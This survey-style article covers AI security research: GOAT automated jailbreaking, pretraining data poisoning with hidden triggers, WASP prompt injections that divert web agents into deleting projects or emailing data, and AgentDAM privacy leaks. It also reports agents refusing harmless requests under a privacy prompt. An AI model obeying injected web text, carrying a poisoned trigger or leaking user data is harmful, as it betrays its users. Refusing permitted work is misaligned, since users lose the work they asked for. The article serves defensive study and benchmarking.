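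The main worry with Code Llama was malicious code. In *Code Llama* (2023), Evtimov and his co-authors reported that some testers experienced in attacking systems and writing malware doubted that the models of the time added much risk. They also gave Code Llama and ChatGPT the prompts testers had written to obtain malicious code, and Code Llama's answers tended to score as safer. However, the scores came from a model Meta had built for Llama 2, which may have favored answers in the style Meta trains for.

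*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes much broader testing, with repeated red teaming of the model's abilities, including its handling of several languages, long documents and tools. Meta separately assessed whether the model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make chemical or biological weapons. It also offered developers classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs. Evtimov and his Microsoft co-authors had recommended much the same arrangement in 2020, with separate defenses around a main model.

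Evtimov was the fifth of 21 authors on *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), Meta's public benchmark for the security risks of models that write code, according to dblp's *Ivan Evtimov* page. The author list does not show which part he did. The benchmark tests whether a model gives programmers insecure code, either when completing existing code or when writing something on request, and whether it helps attackers. The second test uses 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten stages or techniques of a cyberattack.

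The first release tested seven models from Meta and OpenAI. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such benchmarks, the main finding from these tests was that the more capable models suggested insecure code more readily. This matters because programmers are also more likely to trust and use code from a capable model. But seven models are a small basis for a general rule, and all date from 2023 or earlier. Meta extended the benchmark twice by August 2024, and the review calls it the longest-running series of its kind.

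### GOAT: testing by conversation

Two months after DEF CON, the team published an automated tester that holds conversations. In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024) argued that most research on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, did not reflect how ordinary users behave. Researchers searched for a single prompt that would work, often with access to the model's internals or with a very large number of queries. Ordinary users lack that access and the patience for so many queries. They try a trick they have seen online, read the refusal, and ask again in another way. Human testers can do the same, but they are slow and expensive.

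In GOAT, short for Generative Offensive Agent Tester, one language model plays the user and another is the target. The attacking model has a goal and plain-language descriptions of seven known attack techniques. Before each message, it reviews the target's last answer and chooses what to try next. The target sees only the messages, as it would with a human user. Adding a technique requires a new description but no retraining. Evtimov and Grattafiori jointly supervised the project.

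The team used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and limited each conversation to five turns. Another model judged whether any answer was unsafe. The main measure was the share of requests for which at least one of ten conversations produced an unsafe answer. That share was 97% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 88% for GPT-4-Turbo. Both models are now more than two years old, and the figures are of historical interest.

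The figures are also easy to misread, because an attack that usually fails can still succeed at least once in ten attempts. If each conversation had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 97% of the time. Requests differ in difficulty, so the true rate for a single conversation could be quite different from 30%, but it was lower than the rate for ten. Counting ten attempts still seems right for a public chatbot, since a user who fails can open a new conversation.

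GOAT did better than Crescendo, an earlier method that gradually leads a conversation toward a forbidden topic. Pavlova and colleagues gave both methods the same attacking model and a limit of five turns. They noted that Crescendo needs more turns to reach its best results, so part of GOAT's lead may come from the limit. They chose five turns so that every conversation would fit into Llama 2, which could take in less text at once than any other target. In smaller tests on models that could take in more text, GOAT's success rate rose further.

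It is less clear how well GOAT imitates an ordinary user. Its attacking model had learned to help with any request, harmful or not, and was given all seven techniques at the start, which makes it more like a determined user who has read up on jailbreaks. This is probably better for a company testing its own model, because a model that withstands such a user should also withstand a less informed one. Pavlova and colleagues thought that training on the conversations GOAT produces could fix the weaknesses it finds, but they did not test this in the paper.

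### Poisoned training data

Jailbreaks target a finished model, but an attacker can also act much earlier through data poisoning, by putting text on the web and waiting for a company to train on it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoning survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Evtimov co-wrote the paper with Florian Tramèr, among others. The two had previously worked together on the road sign attacks against detectors.

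Earlier experiments had added the poison after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from the web. But outsiders rarely have access to the later stages, where companies select and check their data. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models from scratch, in five sizes from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They replaced 0.1% of the data with poisoned text formatted as chats. They then used a process modeled on Llama 3's to train the models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests.

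They tried four aims. Three depended on a trigger, a particular string of text that sets off the behavior.

| Aim | Intended behavior | Result after chatbot training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Writes gibberish when it sees the trigger | Persisted, with gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Context extraction | Repeats its prompt, including private text, when it sees the trigger | Persisted, and leaked more than a handwritten attack on all but the smallest model |
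| Belief manipulation | Favors a chosen product or a false fact, with no trigger | Persisted, for products and for facts |
| Jailbreaking | Complies with harmful requests when it sees the trigger | Did not measurably persist |

Belief manipulation may be the most troubling of these attacks, because it affects everyone who asks about the subject and a company has an obvious reason to want chatbots to favor its printers. Ordinary testing would miss the denial-of-service attack, because without the trigger, poisoned models wrote gibberish no more often than clean ones.

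The jailbreaking result contradicts what many had expected from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which hidden behavior survived safety training. Hubinger's team had added the behavior after pre-training, using a large amount of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues did not find their result reassuring, because their models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text when the trigger was present. They suspected that the models, which had seen only about 5% of the data in a full training run, were too weak to learn the full behavior.

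The team tested smaller amounts of poison only for denial of service, the strongest attack, which still persisted at 0.001% of the data. They argued that an attacker could realistically poison even 0.1%. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had estimated that well-timed edits could get false text into 6.5% of the English Wikipedia snapshots used for training. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset the team drew on, so such an attacker could poison about 0.27% of that dataset. But this would require vandalizing Wikipedia on an enormous scale, and poisoning the same percentage of a larger dataset would take still more text.

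A year later, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more data. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data, again to make it produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

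For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data, about a sixth of the lowest share at which Zhang and colleagues had found a clear effect. One person could carry out this attack by writing 250 web pages, whereas rewriting a large part of Wikipedia would take an organization. The result also means that adding clean data does not dilute the poison, contrary to what researchers had assumed.

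Neither study produced a working jailbreak from poisoned web pages alone. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish attack during pre-training and did not put those models through chatbot training. In a separate test, in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. They also got a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but they had added the poisoned examples during fine-tuning. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

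Both studies also measured only the text a model writes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examined whether poisoned web pages can still make an agent carry out a harmful action after the training that turns a language model into an agent.

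## Security and privacy of web agents, 2025 and 2026

Web agents are language models that operate websites for a user. Data poisoning has to happen before a model is finished, but anyone can attack a finished web agent by posting instructions on a page it may read. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, measures how often such prompt injections divert an agent and how often the attacker then achieves their goal.

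### How WASP tests an agent

Many earlier tests gave the attacker too much control. Someone who controls a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers directly from the form without hijacking an agent. Other tests counted an attack as successful if the agent printed a harmless phrase.

In WASP, the attacker is an ordinary user of a site that someone else runs. He can open issues and post comments on a copy of the code-sharing site GitLab, and write posts and comments on a copy of the forum Reddit. He cannot change the page layout, create pop-ups or edit what other people wrote, and he has only black-box access to the agent.

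Of the 21 attacker goals, 12 are on GitLab, such as deleting the user's project or making the attacker its owner. The other nine are on Reddit and include changing the email address on the user's account and sending a phishing message. Evtimov and colleagues paired each goal with two easy user tasks on the same site, such as commenting on a post or upvoting it. They wrote each injection both as plain text on the page and as a link with the instruction after a "#" in its address, where the web server ignores it but the agent may read it. These combinations make 84 cases.

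Three measures are used. The first is whether the injection diverted the agent from the user's task, which another model, GPT-4o, judges from the agent's reasoning and actions. The second is stricter and uses fixed rules to check from the final state of the site whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The third is whether the agent still did what the user asked.

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had the worst result. The injections diverted it in 85.7% of cases (72 of 84), and the attacker's goal was achieved in 16.7% (14 of 84). The table's counts for several other agents were also calculated from published rates.

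| Agent | Defense | Diverted, of 84 | Attacker's goal reached, of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with page text and screenshots | None | 36 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, with page text and screenshots | Warning in the prompt | 19 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | None | 29 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Warning in the prompt | 28 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini, in different agent software | Instruction hierarchy | 45 | 0 |
| o1 | Instruction hierarchy | 72 | 14 |
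| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 49 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Warning in the prompt | 43 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 45 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Warning in the prompt | 42 | 3 |

### Security through incompetence

Evtimov and colleagues described the large gap between the two counts as "security through incompetence", a phrase that later papers took up. Most of the attacker's goals required several correct steps in a row, which the agents of early 2025 often could not complete.

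The team labeled GPT-4o's actions by hand for all 21 attacker goals. In nearly half the cases, its first action after reading the injection served the attacker. Sometimes it then returned to the user's task, but often it clicked on something irrelevant. In one case, an agent that was supposed to comment on an issue went to the account settings, as the injection instructed, and then lost track of the reason. It went back to look for the issue but could no longer identify which one the user meant.

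This protection would disappear as agents improved, so Evtimov and colleagues warned that more capable agents could be easier to exploit unless developers added proper defenses. The o1 result is consistent with this warning but is weak evidence for it. On ordinary tasks from the same sites, o1 succeeded 21% of the time and GPT-4o, working from page text alone, succeeded 19% of the time. The attacker reached his goal 13 or 14 times against o1, depending on the setup, and only once against that version of GPT-4o. A two-point difference in ability seems too small to explain this. The software around o1 also kept recent pages in the model's memory, while GPT-4o's showed it only the current page, which may have helped o1 complete the attacks.

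One of the two defenses was a paragraph in the agent's system prompt warning that web pages may contain hostile commands. It nearly halved how often injections diverted GPT-4o but barely changed the rate for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. The team delivered web pages through the lowest-priority channel, so the models should always have followed the user's request over commands in the pages. The injections still diverted both models with this training in more than half the cases.

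That is a poor result for instruction hierarchy, but it does not show that the training made things worse. The team had no usable run of o1 without the training, and the GPT-4o mini runs with and without it used different agent software. When the team moved the setup instructions from the "system" message to the "developer" message, diversions of o1 fell from 72 to 49, while completed attacks fell only from 14 to 13.

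These attacks assumed that the attacker knew what the user had asked for. Without that knowledge, the injections diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 32% of cases instead of 50%, and no attack reached its goal. Both tests included the warning. Evtimov and colleagues listed as limitations that WASP covers only two sites and that people wrote all its injections by hand from a few templates. Evtimov also co-wrote a later study that used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to produce stronger prompt injections automatically.

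### What newer agents do

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, including Evtimov's earlier collaborator Florian Tramèr, reported that by mid-2026 WASP's original attacks no longer succeeded against recent models. They also criticized the benchmark's design because an agent can post "we are working on it" under an issue without reading the issue, so it may never take in the injected text.

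Nikolić and colleagues therefore gave the agent a task that required it to read the issue, posting one comment if the issue mentioned critical data loss and another if it did not. They also gave the issues less suspicious titles and rewrote the injections, in three cases with the help of a model that revised its text after each failure. The strengthened attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in 17% of cases, and in 8% when the prompt included WASP's warning. Nikolić and colleagues used only the 12 GitLab goals, so 17% is about two attacks, and the difference between the rates could easily be due to chance.

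Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) noted in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that WASP's user tasks take one or two steps, while some of the attacker's goals require visits to several pages. An agent may therefore seem to resist an injection only because obeying it takes too many steps. They adapted 42 of the tasks so that the attacker's goal was sometimes on the same page, sometimes one page away and sometimes farther.

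Even so, the attacks succeeded in only 4.8% of these tasks against an agent using Qwen3.8-27B and 7.1% against one using GPT-5.6 Luna, both without added defenses. On 65 tasks from another benchmark, the rates were 46.2% and 38.5%. In those tasks, the agent had to read the hostile text, which presented the harmful action as a necessary step. The Qwen figures count an attack as successful if it worked in any of three runs, while the GPT figures come from single runs, so the two models' rates are not directly comparable.

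The agents' ability to ignore the injected text in many cases probably explains the low rates on the WASP tasks here, which supports the objection from Nikolić and colleagues. Incompetence cannot explain them, because GPT-5.6 Luna completed 97.6% of the user's tasks on the adapted WASP set, and many of the attacker's goals were now easy to reach. The two sets of tasks also differ in their sites and wording, so the need to read may not account for the whole gap.

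The strongest models did better. Seip and colleagues chose ten tasks they considered hard and ran them on Anthropic's models with the company's usual safety filters. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, but two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which both times emailed a sales report to an impostor whose address resembled a colleague's. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, a 2026 benchmark, injections worked in 25% of tasks on average across six models, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

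In a public competition reported in 2026, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's capability was only weakly linked to its robustness.

This partly answers WASP's warning. The most capable models did not do worst, so greater ability does not reliably make agents easier to exploit. But the warning was about agents without proper defenses, and by then companies had trained their models against prompt injection. It also concerned what happens after an injection has diverted an agent. A more capable model may be diverted less often and still do more damage when it is. Even at the lowest rate, about one attempt in 200 worked, which is a risk for an agent that reads thousands of pages written by strangers.

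### Defenses outside the model

Both groups of critics proposed keeping hostile text away from the agent. The system by Nikolić and colleagues shows the agent placeholders instead of text or images that the site's owner cannot vouch for, such as comments and reviews. If the agent needs information from that content, it asks a second, isolated model, which can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so it cannot pass on an instruction to delete a project. None of the strengthened WASP attacks succeeded, and the agent still completed all the user's tasks.

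A hostile post could still make the second model falsely answer "yes" when the agent asks whether this is the project the user meant. The system also depends on correct labels for untrusted text. Nikolić and colleagues found that a language model could produce most of these labels when a site's owner had not provided them. When Seip and colleagues tried that method with two other models, the agent could still see 37% to 44% of the untrusted free text they checked.

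Their own system hides everything by default and reveals only what there is reason to trust. It blocked all of that text, and every attack failed. It also made the agent less useful. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the protected agent completed 39% of a set of ordinary computer tasks, compared with 58% for the unprotected agent.

In 2025 Meta published a simpler approach, the "Agents Rule of Two", without naming authors. Under this guidance, an agent that works without human supervision should have no more than two of three properties: it handles untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. A WASP agent on GitLab has all three, since it reads strangers' comments, has the owner's access to a project and can change its settings. The rule is meant to limit the harm from injections, on the assumption that some will succeed,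 much like the approach in Evtimov's 2020 paper with Microsoft. But the most useful agents need all three properties, so the rule would often require human supervision.

### AgentDAM: leaks without an attacker

An agent can also harm its user without being attacked, by putting private information where it does not belong. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether web agents practice data minimization, which means using personal information only where a task requires it. Evtimov and Chuan Guo contributed equally to the work, which the team also presented at NeurIPS 2025.

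The benchmark has 246 tasks on copies of Reddit, GitLab and a shopping site. In each task, the agent receives an instruction and a document, such as a chat or a series of emails, that contains the information it needs and also sensitive facts it doesn't need. These facts fall into six categories, including health, money, religion and employment. In one task, an agent had to comment on a proposed code change after reading a conversation between colleagues. It correctly approved the change but also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence in the comment.

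People wrote the outline of each story and the list of facts to protect, and a language model expanded them into realistic documents. GPT-4o then checked each of the agent's actions for those facts by meaning as well as exact wording, because an agent can reveal an illness or an employer without copying a phrase.

The table shows the results before and after the team added a privacy prompt. In the prompt, the team told the agent that the document might contain information it should not use, explained what counts as sensitive and gave worked examples.

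| Model | Leaked before | Leaked after | Task completed before | Task completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 and Claude each completed about a third of the tasks, but GPT-4o mini leaked about four times as often as the other two. Competence therefore does not explain the main differences in leakage, although an incompetent agent could look private because giving up early leaves it less chance to leak anything.

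The prompt reduced leaks, but agents completed slightly fewer tasks, mostly because they refused harmless requests. The number of tasks in which at least one model leaked something fell from 162 to 73, out of 246. Most of that drop was in tasks that involved writing Reddit posts, where the count fell from 89 to 18. In the other 150 tasks it fell only from 73 to 55, and for GitLab comments it rose from 10 to 11. The team also tried having a model remove the unneeded facts from the document beforehand, but the results were unsatisfactory.

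Zharmagambetov and colleagues argued that asking a model whether it would be proper to share a fact makes it look more careful than it is in practice. Their published comparison appears to use task completion rates instead of privacy scores, which exaggerates the gap. With the privacy scores from their main results, the argument still holds for GPT-4o mini and for GPT-4o, which answered correctly 91.5% of the time but avoided leaks in only 63.8% of tasks. For GPT-4 Turbo the two figures are nearly equal, and both Llama models did better in practice than when asked. Testing agents in action is still worthwhile, because the models' answers were poor predictors of how well they avoided leaks, with errors in both directions.

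The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) jointly tested whether agents leak data in 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. They noted that people and automated judges can disagree about what counts as a leak. This is also a reason for caution about AgentDAM's rates, which depend on GPT-4o's judgment.

*GapLeak* (2026) identified a limit of data minimization, which restricts what data an agent may use but often leaves more sensitive sources within its reach. An agent that lacks a piece of information may search those sources, and a manipulated website can then get the agent to disclose what it found. Instructions to use as little data as possible only partly reduced these leaks, and the agents completed fewer tasks. AgentDAM could not detect this problem because it gives the agent the document it needs and includes no attacker.

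### Training an attacker and a defender together

The GOAT team had left open whether training on automated attacks would make a model safer. Evtimov and his co-authors tested one form of this training in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025). Their method, AdvGame, trains two language models at once, an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites a request without changing its meaning, and the defender answers it. Each keeps adapting to the other, whereas earlier methods usually trained them in turns.

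The defender learns to maximize

E[ R(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

Here x is the rewritten request, y is the defender's answer, R is the reward for a good answer, and E is the average over many requests. π(y|x) is the probability that the defender gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives it. The second term penalizes the defender for moving far from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, a judge model picks the better of two answers rather than scoring each one, because such models are poor at scoring consistently.

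The attacker wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so the defender has to learn to tell the two apart. If the attacker's aim were simply the reverse of the defender's, it could also win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a proper refusal.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, the success rate of ready-made attacks from HarmBench, a public test set, fell from 31.6% to 4.7%. Attacks that adapted to the trained model succeeded more often, but their success rates also fell, from 45.0% to 7.2% for one that writes readable prompts and from 61.6% to 25.3% for one that adds meaningless strings of characters. The model kept its score on a general knowledge test.

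Llama 3.1 8B improved less evenly. The success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 25.0% to 7.4%, but a set of well-known jailbreak prompts still worked 42.0% of the time, down from 49.3%. On one test of harmless requests that look suspicious, the share Llama answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, although it did slightly better on another. Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as slight, which is fair for Qwen, which still answered 94.4% on the first test, but Llama's loss is large enough for users to notice.

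It is also unclear how much the defender gains from training against an attacker that improves. When the team trained Qwen against an attacker that did not improve, HarmBench attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time, barely more than with the full method. The difference was larger on another set of jailbreaks, at 16.6% compared with 8.5% for the full method. Training without averaging the models over recent steps raised the HarmBench rate much more, to 19.9%.

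All these tests used harmful requests in chat, so they do not show whether the method would protect a web agent when its user makes a harmless request but a stranger's comment contains different instructions.

Evtimov also contributed to OpenApps, which tests whether agents still work when an app's appearance or content changes and was presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. The WASP and AgentDAM papers list him at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, in spring 2025. FAIR is also his latest confirmed affiliation, listed in the version of Paulus and colleagues' AdvGame paper in the 2026 proceedings of the machine learning conference ICML.
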